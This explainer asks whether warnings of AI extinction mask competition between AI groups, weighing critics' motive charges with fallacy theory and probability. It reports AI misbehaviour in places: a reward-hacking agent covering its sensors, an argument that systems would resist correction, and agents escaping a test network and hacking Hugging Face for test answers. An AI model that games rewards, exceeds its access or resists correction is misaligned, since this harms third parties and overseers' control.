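# Are Warnings About Superintelligent AI a Cover for Competition Between AI Research Groups?

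## What are the warnings, and what do the critics allege?

Researchers, executives and campaigners have warned that future artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. Many of them also build AI, sell it, or depend on grants to study its risks, and critics allege that they benefit from the warnings. These critics say that talk of extinction makes a product look powerful, invites rules that hurt smaller rivals, and draws money and attention to some research groups at the expense of others. The worry is older than any of the companies involved; Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage.

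The warnings mostly concern systems that do not exist yet. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, including science, strategy and persuasion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. An inescapable tyranny would qualify, but a conventional world war would not, because humanity could recover from it. The public argument is nearly always about extinction, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes to use the term mainly in that sense.

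### The argument for danger

One route to disaster is misuse, for instance a small group that uses AI to design a pathogen. That route does not need superintelligence. The route that gets most attention in the literature runs through "misaligned" systems, meaning systems with goals that conflict with human interests. Swoboda and colleagues lay out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and this turned out to include his food. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites a case from the laboratory: researchers rewarded a simulated agent for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.
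2. Almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running, to gather resources and to protect the goal from change, since a system that someone has switched off achieves nothing. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.
3. Capability may outgrow oversight. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines could set off a rapid series of improvements, each making the next one easier. The current name for this is recursive self-improvement.
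4. When the operators notice that the goal is wrong and try to correct it, the system has a reason to resist them.
5. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion would probably win that contest, and people might then have no way to regain control.

Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on building superintelligence, so he is not neutral. The outline is still fair. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes much the same chain to 12 speakers.

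Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the argument, disputes the step from "power would be useful" to "the system will take it". He says money would help with many of his own goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So even if power helps with most goals, it doesn't follow that most intelligent agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, as the argument requires. He adds that modern language models understand instructions far better than the tomato agent did. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person a tumour to speed up cancer research, it refused on moral grounds.

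The distinction is stronger than the anecdote, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent will do halfway through a task. In July 2026, the month after Thorstad's paper, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped their test network and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test, as the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* recounts. The agents took access they had no permission for in pursuit of a trivial goal, which is roughly what the argument predicts. But this falls far short of control over humanity, so Thorstad's demand for evidence about degree still stands. Rose Hadshar concluded in a 2023 review of the evidence, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses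 a large existential risk or that it poses none.

### The groups involved

Frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers, engineers and very large amounts of capital. They also employ many of the AI-safety researchers, who study how to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Other safety researchers work at nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety or at dedicated laboratories such as Redwood Research, and grantmakers such as Open Philanthropy fund such work. The boundary between the companies and the safety organisations is unclear. Thorstad, for example, names OpenAI and Anthropic alongside the nonprofits in a footnote listing organisations that devote significant resources to existential risk from AI.

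AI-ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares papers on AI ethics with papers on AI safety. Bias, fairness, working conditions and the environment feature much more in the ethics papers, while only the safety papers use the language of catastrophic risk.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely write together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, gathered 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keyword. They found 2,874 purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and only 609 that mixed the two. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Their "safety" label includes technical work on robustness, so a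 safety paper in this count may have nothing to do with extinction. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), financial interests and competition contribute to the split, but treating them as the only cause would be simplistic.

Academic computer scientists disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's systems, said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute considers the claim that AI could destroy humanity very unlikely and speculative.

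Some businesses would gain if everybody ignored the warnings. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, sell the processors that laboratories use to train their models, so a slowdown in training threatens their sales. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the laboratories' fears a "distraction". Publishers of open models, which anyone may download and run, cannot recall a model once copies are in circulation, so a law that made developers responsible for every later use would burden them most.

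### The 2023 statement

The best-known warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability or date and proposes no law. Its stated purpose was to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern.

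Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of signatories that day at more than 350. They included the chief executives of three frontier laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes in its list of names that leaders of Meta, which publishes open models, had not signed.

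The signatories do not divide neatly by commercial interest. Emad Mostaque signed while he ran Stability AI, which also published open models. The climate scientist Alan Robock and the former United Nations disarmament official Angela Kane signed too, though neither had an obvious commercial interest in the statement. But the executives' names immediately raised suspicion about the motive. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), published the same day, discussed whether the statement was a marketing ploy.

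### The accusation, and why it sharpened in 2026

The blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) describes three versions of the accusation against companies and rejects them all. The first is that the warnings are hype, meant to suggest that software clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for office work. Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) and Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) both make this charge. The second is that the warnings distract from harms AI is causing now. The third, which Alexander says is the most popular, is regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape rules for their own benefit. In NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng says companies stoke fear so that regulators will block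 cheaper, freely available models. The accusation against nonprofits and university groups, which have no models to sell, is that alarm brings them grants and influence.

In autumn 2026 the warnings came while the companies were trying to raise capital. Anthropic and OpenAI had each filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public. Over the summer laboratories disclosed several incidents like the Hugging Face attack, and in September Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk joined the call. That same month the press obtained Anthropic's draft prospectus, the document that describes a company to prospective shareholders. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, was telling investors that its technology posed "existential risks to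 humanity".

The public version followed on 26 October, with 93 of its 335 pages on risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Length proves little, since companies going public routinely list every risk their lawyers can identify, but the timing raised the question of motive. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report from September, asked what the companies had to gain, and a market analyst told its reporters that the calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors. President Trump dismissed the talk of danger as a "hoax". OpenAI's conduct fits the investor theory less well, because Altman had by then signalled that his company would not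 go ahead with its listing amid the safety problems.

### Motive, effect and danger

People on both sides of this debate tend to treat three separate claims as one. The motive claim is that people warn of extinction because the warnings benefit them. The effect claim is that the warnings benefit certain groups, whatever the speakers intend. The danger claim is that superintelligent AI poses a serious existential risk.

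Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that the beams in her attic are rotten. He may have invented the rot to get work, but she hires nobody. Then the motive claim is true of him, but he gained nothing and the beams are sound. Or he may sincerely mistake an old water stain for rot and win the contract. Then he profits from the warning, although he wasn't seeking work and the roof was fine. Or he may be honest and right, and she gives the repair to her cousin. Then the danger is real, although he neither sought a profit nor made one.

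Some critics accept that advanced AI is dangerous but distrust the companies that warn about it. In November 2026 at least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a "misanthropic statement" against Anthropic, as The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported on the eve of the company's expected stock-market debut. They accused it of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", a complaint similar to the sceptics'. The signatories included Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who told prospective investors that they would be risking the lives of their loved ones. He objects that Anthropic warns of uncontrollable systems in public while it races to build them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, also fears catastrophe, and he told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was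 a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to prevent one.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the charge of distraction as a formal argument. Its premises are that talk of existential risk raises investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions and turns legislators' attention to the future, and that these effects draw effort away from present harms. Someone could accept every premise and still think extinction likely, because none of them addresses whether a superintelligent system would be dangerous.

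Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. To judge motive, it helps to know what the speakers believed before they had anything to sell, and what they have given up since. Sales figures, statutes and grant budgets are relevant to the claim about the warnings' effects. Judging the danger requires examining the AI systems themselves and arguments like the one Thorstad disputes.

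## Who makes the accusation, and on what grounds?

The accusation is older than ChatGPT, and its first targets were Elon Musk and a few small nonprofits. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) catalogues objections, mostly from the 2010s, to the idea that AI is dangerous, and some of these concern motive. Steelberg, writing in Quartz in 2017, described public warnings about AI as news manipulation and a way to win the technical arms race. His example was Musk, who kept developing AI despite his stated fears. Presumably a warning helps because rivals slow down, or regulators slow them down, while the person who gave it carries on.

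Others accused Musk of warning about AI to attract customers. A 2020 article by Spencer was titled *Elon Musk Is Faking AI Dread for His Neuralink Startup*. Neuralink makes brain implants, which might well appeal to people who fear falling behind machines.

In 2016 Eray Özkural accused the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, of pretending to save the world in order to make money. He thought it had inspired other "half-scammy organizations", including the Future of Life Institute. A year later he made a different accusation, describing the campaign for beneficial AI as a plot by America's financial elite.

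Cathy O'Neil complained in the Boston Review in 2017 that worries about superintelligent AI drew attention away from the harm algorithms were already causing. She pointed to higher insurance prices for people with poor credit scores and longer prison sentences for black people. Critics like her found the preoccupation with a distant future elitist.

Some sceptics of the period worried instead that alarm would ruin the field. The computer scientist Peter Bentley thought the people who built AI stood to lose from the warnings. He feared that alarm would bring regulation, turn AI into "a dirty phrase" and set off another "AI winter", a period when research funding falls because of disappointment with the field.

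Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reject the charges about motive. They note that Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before Steelberg's article, and they find it odd that nonprofits seeking money would pick such a niche subject. But Yampolskiy is an AI-safety researcher himself, and the two cite the critics to refute them, so the accusations may seem cruder than they were.

### 2023: the large laboratories become the target

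On 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement came out, a researcher of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with human-level abilities) argued in The Conversation that companies had a commercial incentive to "manufacture fear". Almost everything needed to build ChatGPT had already appeared in published research, the researcher wrote, so competitors could copy it, and free alternatives were on their way. According to a memo purportedly leaked from Google, neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", business jargon for a barrier to competitors. Then Altman suggested at a White House meeting that the government license the developers it trusted to train AI models, and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI remarked that licences "are a kinda moat".

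Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, made the charge more bluntly that October. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source models, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He called this fear a weapon for lobbyists seeking laws that would badly damage the open-source community. TechNewsWorld reported his remarks in *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* and asked other people in the field how the scheme would work.

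One of them, the policy analyst Aswin Prabhakar, described two ways that strict rules could reduce competition. Large firms have the money and expertise to comply with demanding rules, while start-ups often don't. Developers may also stop sharing models freely if they could be held liable for other people's misuse. Neither effect depends on whether the executives who asked for strict rules were sincere.

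Soon after President Biden issued an executive order on AI, much of it looked to Ala Shaabana, whose foundation develops open AI, like "Big Tech trying to close the door behind them". He complained that the order obliged companies to report the training of their models. Companies like Meta, OpenAI and Google have whole divisions to deal with such demands, he said, but small developers don't.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were doing "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting a regulatory capture of the industry, as Tangermann reports in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. LeCun was worried about more than market share, because he expects AI systems to become the repository of all human knowledge and culture, which a few companies could then control. He argued that only open platforms would let everyone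 contribute. On this view, the fear of runaway machines leads people to accept a worse danger, the concentration of power in a handful of firms.

These critics also make a separate argument, that the danger isn't real. LeCun told the Financial Times that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. The researcher in The Conversation made a similar point: if intelligence brought limitless power, more scientists would be billionaires. The argument for danger doesn't depend on a desire to dominate, only on power being useful for most goals, so LeCun's remark doesn't quite address it. The point about billionaires comes closer, because it casts doubt on whether intelligence is enough to get power.

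### 2026: the tobacco comparison

By 2026 many critics thought the industry wanted to escape rules altogether. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 17 April 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. Kayser-Bril heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making in Europe. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York because new findings about smoking might lead the government to restrict it. They decided to call for more research rather than fight the findings directly. Other industries copied them, and Kayser-Bril says that Meta and YouTube were still doing so in March 2026, when their experts told a court that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction.

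AI executives, in his account, pursue the same goal by the opposite method. They talk up the future danger of their product rather than playing it down, which makes its current harms look small by comparison. He adds that even the nuclear industry, which has experience with catastrophic risk, never tried this.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. He finds that policy documents from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention societal collapse among the risks of AI. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which the companies saw as a threat to profits. That March Musk and other executives called for a pause in the training of more powerful language models, but according to Kayser-Bril none of them kept to it. In September the Commission's president,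 Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months after that, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

Kayser-Bril also thinks Musk had done this before. In 2013 Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system of passenger capsules that existed only in theory, and Kayser-Bril says his aim was to block plans for a high-speed railway in California.

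This sequence is suggestive, but it would look much the same if von der Leyen had simply found the scientists persuasive. Kayser-Bril partly concedes this when he supposes that politicians and journalists found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias.

### September 2026: the critics on the left

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, supported him and said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. Their warnings received extensive news coverage, and critics responded within days.

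The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx makes a commercial version of the accusation in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026). He thinks that stories of rogue agents and civilisational disaster bring AI companies press coverage and impress potential investors. He considers the companies' environmental damage a greater threat. Zeteo published his essay a day after it ran the opposing case by the AI researcher Nate Soares.

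Richard Seymour's essay in Jacobin, published the same day as Marx's, explains the mechanism in more detail. He argues that the warning works as a claim on investment, because a technology powerful enough to destroy everyone also seems to deserve a huge share of society's resources. Seymour calls this criti-hype, Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts and spreads a seller's inflated account of a technology's power. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of the essay, sets out the rest of his case.

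First, Seymour denies that a language model has intentions. He argues that it has no ends of its own and no will that persists over time, so talk of its "goals" may describe how it behaves but doesn't show that it wants anything. He interprets the attack on Hugging Face the same way. OpenAI had connected its models to tools that let them act online and had loosened the safety restrictions to see what they could do. In his view, the programs did what their makers had set them up to do, and describing it as an escape made them look more autonomous than they were.

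He may be right that nobody rebelled. But a program can break into a company's servers without having a will of its own, and people who fear such systems mostly worry about what the systems do.

Second, Seymour argues that the danger serves as a reason to keep building. If the careful companies slowed down, the reasoning goes, careless ones would overtake them. So the same people can present AI as both a threat to the species and something they must develop as fast as possible.

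Seymour thinks companies inflate their scientific achievements in the same way. OpenAI announced that thousands of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Seymour objects that OpenAI first worked from results by two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. When he wrote, the work had not been peer reviewed, and the Clay Mathematics Institute still counted the problem as unsolved.

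Meanwhile, he says, the opposition is distracted from other problems. Employers can use the prospect of automation to hold down wages long before machines can replace anyone. Data centres consume water, energy and materials, and may become useless if the investment bubble deflates. Criminals can already use poorly protected systems for fraud, blackmail and sabotage. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) likewise describes the threat of apocalypse as a way to misdirect both opposition and regulation.

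People on the left disagree about this. Eight days before it published Seymour's essay, Jacobin ran Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which accepts that AI poses existential risks and concludes that managing them means taking on the industry's power. Lovely's list of risks starts with extreme disruption of the labour market, so "existential" has a broader meaning here than in the extinction debate.

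### A version from the right

Conservative critics often suspect the state more than the companies. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* compares AI warnings to climate warnings, in which somebody predicts a catastrophe, insists that only sweeping government action can prevent it, and makes new predictions when the date passes. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who published *The End of Nature* in 1989, signed the 2023 extinction statement and gave the neglect of climate warnings as his reason. The Dossier takes this as a sign that the threats are interchangeable and that the proposed remedy is always central control.

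This is a partisan newsletter, and its leading example is irrelevant because Senator Bernie Sanders's report warned about the loss of nearly 100 million American jobs, not about extinction. The suspicion is still worth including because, in this version, politicians gain and the companies are among the losers.

### What the warnings are supposed to bring, and to whom

| Alleged gain | Who gets it | Who makes the charge |
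|---|---|---|
| Rules that burden smaller and open-source rivals | The largest laboratories | Ng in TechNewsWorld; LeCun in Tangermann; The Conversation |
| Weaker rules on present harms | AI companies generally | Kayser-Bril; Seymour in Internazionale |
| Sales and investment | AI companies; Musk's Neuralink | Marx; Seymour in Jacobin; Spencer |
| A lead over other developers | Whoever warns and keeps building | Steelberg |
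| A justification for the race | Laboratories that call themselves careful | Seymour in Internazionale |
| Research money | Nonprofits that study the danger | Özkural |
| More power for the state | Politicians who favour central control | The Dossier |

Ng thinks the companies want legislation, and Kayser-Bril thinks they want to avoid it. Both could be partly right, because a company could consistently ask for licences for very powerful future models while resisting rules on biased hiring software. But a law that burdened the largest laboratories and left small developers alone would count against Ng's version, and strict new rules on discrimination would count against Kayser-Bril's. If a critic treats every possible law as further proof of a plot, no evidence could test the claim.

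### Deceit or convenient belief

The critics also disagree about whether the people who warn believe what they say. Özkural and Spencer alleged plain fraud. Ng described companies creating fear because they dislike competition, and LeCun wrote of "fear-mongering campaigns", so both describe something deliberate. The headline on Marx's essay also attributes a purpose to the industry, which is to "fill its pockets".

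Kayser-Bril wavers on whether the executives conspired. He writes of the strategy's "duplicity" and imagines that they might have agreed on it in secret in spring 2023, as the cigarette makers did at the Plaza. Then he says it is more likely that they saw how well the story worked and pushed ahead with it. If so, they were opportunists who may have believed the story.

Seymour's theory can be true even if nobody is lying, because a researcher who says she is frightened of her employer's model makes it sound equally impressive whether or not she means it.

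Philip Ball comes closest to granting that the fear is sincere. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), he argued that the technology companies had spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and that they now seem to believe it. Believing that AI is so dangerous flatters them, because the myth attributes the danger to their cleverness. Ball also blames journalists for assuming that the people who build a technology must know best where it will lead.

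Testing these two kinds of charge requires different evidence. Private letters in which an executive admitted to inventing the danger would prove deceit, and letters full of real dread would be strong evidence against it. Such dread wouldn't refute Ball's charge, since a belief can be sincere and still survive mainly because it suits the people who hold it. His charge is therefore harder to disprove, but it is also much milder. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ball complains that reporters treated this belief as expertise and hardly asked where it came from.

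## Does a motive to warn show that the warning is false?

A motive to warn does not show that the warning is false. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to judge a claim true or false by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that voters would otherwise reject her. Her reason is poor, but the position may still be correct. Klement adds that if she had taken the position at the cost of campaign donations, people might admire her courage, but that wouldn't make her right either.

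It's especially hard to show that a belief is false from the way someone came to hold it, because unreliable sources are rarely wrong consistently. Klement mentions the magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions and is right about half the time. To infer falsehood, a critic needs a source that produces more false beliefs than true ones, such as a teenager's determination to believe the opposite of whatever his parents believe. Greed and wishful thinking usually just lead people to ignore the facts, so the resulting beliefs may still happen to be true.

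A closely related mistake is the circumstantial ad hominem, which textbooks usually define as dismissing a view because self-interest supposedly lies behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* follows this definition and gives the example of a factory owner whose studies show that his pollution is within the legal limit. The studies serve his interests, but they may still be sound.

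The philosopher Douglas Walton uses the term more narrowly, for the charge that a person's conduct contradicts what he says. *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) classes the charge that he stands to gain as a separate type, called the bias type. AI companies face both charges. Paris Marx accuses them of bias, and Max Tegmark accuses Anthropic of inconsistency for racing to build what it warns about.

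Krabbe and Walton give the example of Wilma, a coal company board member who can be accused of something whatever she says about acid rain. If she says that people exaggerate the problem, her opponent can point to her financial interest, and if she says that it is serious, he can ask why she works for a company that causes it. An AI laboratory executive has the same difficulty, since critics can accuse him of protecting sales if he calls his models safe and of hypocrisy or hype if he calls them deadly. Because critics can accuse him either way, their accusations can't help anyone work out which of the two statements is true.

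Krabbe and Walton think it's reasonable to bring up Wilma's job, and that she should then respond, for instance by pointing out that an independent agency reached the same conclusion. It's a mistake to treat the accusation as the end of the discussion.

Some philosophers go further and deny that this is a fallacy. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, argues that people who make personal attacks are seldom trying to prove a claim false. Woods, in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, sees no logical mistake in using an opponent's circumstances to raise a provisional doubt. Several critics of the AI companies, including Yann LeCun and Richard Seymour, deserve this charitable reading, because they accuse the companies of self-interest but also give separate reasons for doubting the danger. Still, the accusation may persuade an audience more than it should. Yap, in *Ad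 Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, argues that unconscious bias can make an irrelevant attack effective even on people who recognise that it's irrelevant.

### When motive matters

Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, lists questions to ask about an ad hominem attack, including whether the speaker's argument depends on his credibility. He imagines a mother who smokes and tells her child not to. If she only says that smoking is bad for you, the child may reasonably wonder whether she means it. But if she produces evidence of lungs ruined by smoking, her habit doesn't change what the evidence shows.

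Warnings about AI can rest on an argument or on the speaker's word. If a researcher argues that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources, anyone can examine that argument, as Thorstad does, without knowing who pays the researcher. If she instead says that she has worked with an unreleased model and it frightens her, she is asking for trust, and it makes sense to ask what she gains. *The Social Epistemology of Argument* argues that a speaker's trustworthiness is relevant when people lack the expertise to check a claim and must rely on the speaker's word.

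A speaker's motive matters a little even when anyone can check his argument. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists distinguish between information a speaker can withhold but not falsify and information he can freely lie about. A checkable argument resembles the first kind, because the speaker can't make a bad step good but can leave out the best objection. Reading his opponents remedies this, whatever his motives are.

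Asking about motive is also fair when someone argues that AI must be dangerous because so many experts say so. This is an argument from the origin of a belief, since it assumes that the experts believe in the danger because they have seen evidence of it. Klement points out that a critic may answer such an argument by offering a better explanation of the belief. The 2023 extinction statement gives no argument and persuades almost entirely through the names below it, so asking what the signatories had to gain is a legitimate reply to anyone who cites it as proof. If the reply succeeds, the statement is no longer evidence that AI is dangerous, though it isn't evidence that AI is safe either.

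### How far a warning should move an estimate

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, propose using probability to measure an argument's strength by how far it should change a person's degree of belief. The size of that change depends on what the person already believed and on how well the evidence distinguishes the claim from the alternatives.

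Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new technology is dangerous. (All the numbers here are invented.) A disinterested expert would have a 60% chance of warning about it if it is dangerous and a 10% chance if it isn't. Out of 1,000 such technologies, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless. The expert would warn about 60 of the dangerous ones and 90 of the harmless ones, so 60 of his 150 warnings would be correct. After hearing a warning, the listener should therefore raise her estimate from 10% to 40%.

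An expert with a stake in the matter is quicker to warn. Suppose the danger is real in 10% of cases, and he warns in 90% of those and in 80% of the rest. In 1,000 cases, he gives 90 correct warnings and 720 false alarms, so hearing a warning from him raises the estimated chance of danger only from 10% to about 11%. A warning from someone who would warn whether or not the danger was real leaves the estimate at 10%.

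How much a warning should change the estimated probability of danger depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives the new odds. For example, a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and a ratio of 6 turns them into 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%.

| Speaker | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after the warning |
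|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 40% |
| Interested | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | about 11% |
| Warns in any case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Hides real dangers, advertises imaginary ones | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | about 5% |

Only the last speaker's warning should lower anyone's estimate of the danger, because he is more likely to give it when there is none. Anyone who treats the companies' alarm as a sign that AI is safe must think the companies are like him. That is possible, since a firm that knew its product was deadly might keep quiet for fear of lawsuits, while a firm with a harmless product could boast about its power without risk. But fear of lawsuits can also push a firm to disclose a danger, since shareholders may sue a company that hid a serious risk from them. Most critics describe a company more like the second or third speaker, which would raise the alarm whether or not it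 had grounds. If they are right, its warnings are almost no evidence either way, and people should keep roughly the estimate they had before.

The number of people giving a warning matters less than it seems to, because they may not have reached their views independently. Two disinterested experts who investigated separately would raise the estimate from 10% to 80%. If the second had only read the first one's report, the estimate would stay at the 40% produced by the first expert's warning. The same formula gives a ridiculous result for the 350 or so people who first signed the extinction statement if their views are treated as independent. Even if each of them were as unreliable as the interested expert in the table, their combined warning would make the danger a near certainty, at odds of many trillions to one.

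The experts who give the warning did not all reach their views independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Many had read the same books and knew one another, and some worked for the same companies. Public officials who repeat the warning add even less evidence if they take it from the experts. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in 2023 that there was maybe a 15% chance of AI killing everyone. She is a lawyer and was presumably relying on what others had told her. Sceptics who repeat each other's arguments should be given less weight for the same reason.

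### Cheap talk and costly signals

The discussion so far assumes that the listener knows how often each speaker warns. In practice, speakers choose what to say, knowing that listeners will allow for their interests. Economists call such communication cheap talk when it is, in the words of Aumann and Hart's *Long Cheap Talk* (2003), "unmediated, non-binding, and payoff-irrelevant". Payoff-irrelevant means that the words themselves don't change what anyone gains or loses.

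The classic analysis, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), models a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In this model, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth, and communication can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that the sender can reveal everything when their interests are identical, and that the message is useless when their interests are directly opposed.

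Suppose a danger lies somewhere on a scale from 0 to 10, with every level equally likely, and a regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger requires. A laboratory knows the level but wants the rules one point stricter, because they would hurt its rivals more. If the regulator believed the exact figures the laboratory reported, the laboratory would add a point to each one, so the regulator can't believe them.

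A vaguer report can still be honest. Suppose the laboratory says only "low" for anything below 3 and "high" for anything above it, and the regulator responds with the middle of each range, 1.5 or 6.5. If the laboratory sees a danger of 2, it wants rules of strictness 3, which is closer to 1.5, so it truthfully reports "low". If it sees a danger of 4, it wants 5, which is closer to 6.5, so it truthfully reports "high". But "high" now covers everything from 3 to 10, so the regulator learns that there is some danger but little about how large it is. If the laboratory wanted the rules at least 2.5 points stricter, the regulator would learn nothing even from these vaguer reports.

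A conflict of interest doesn't automatically make a warning worthless. That depends on how large the conflict is, which an outsider may find hard to judge.

Actions can be more convincing than words. A costly signal is an act that requires too much sacrifice to be worthwhile for someone who doesn't believe what it conveys. This sacrifice discourages false alarms more than sincere warnings. Suppose that, in the table, it lowers the interested expert's chance of warning from 0.9 to 0.5 when the danger is real and from 0.8 to 0.1 when it isn't. His warning would then raise the estimate to about 36% instead of 11%.

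A statement against interest is persuasive for the same reason. If a roofer tells a homeowner that the beams are rotten in a roof he built and promised to repair for free, she has good reason to believe him. A company's warning about its own product would be similar if it drove away customers or investors. But if the warning attracts them, as Marx and Seymour claim, the company gives up nothing. An alarming warning doesn't necessarily hurt the company that issues it, so its effect on customers and investors has to be measured.

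A researcher who gives up a well-paid job to issue a warning probably believes it, but people have made large sacrifices for false beliefs. Her sacrifice is evidence of danger only to the extent that she was able to judge whether the danger was real.

### What interest does to research

The best evidence that money distorts judgement comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review that Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017, covers 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50 of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers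 rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first result and low for the second.

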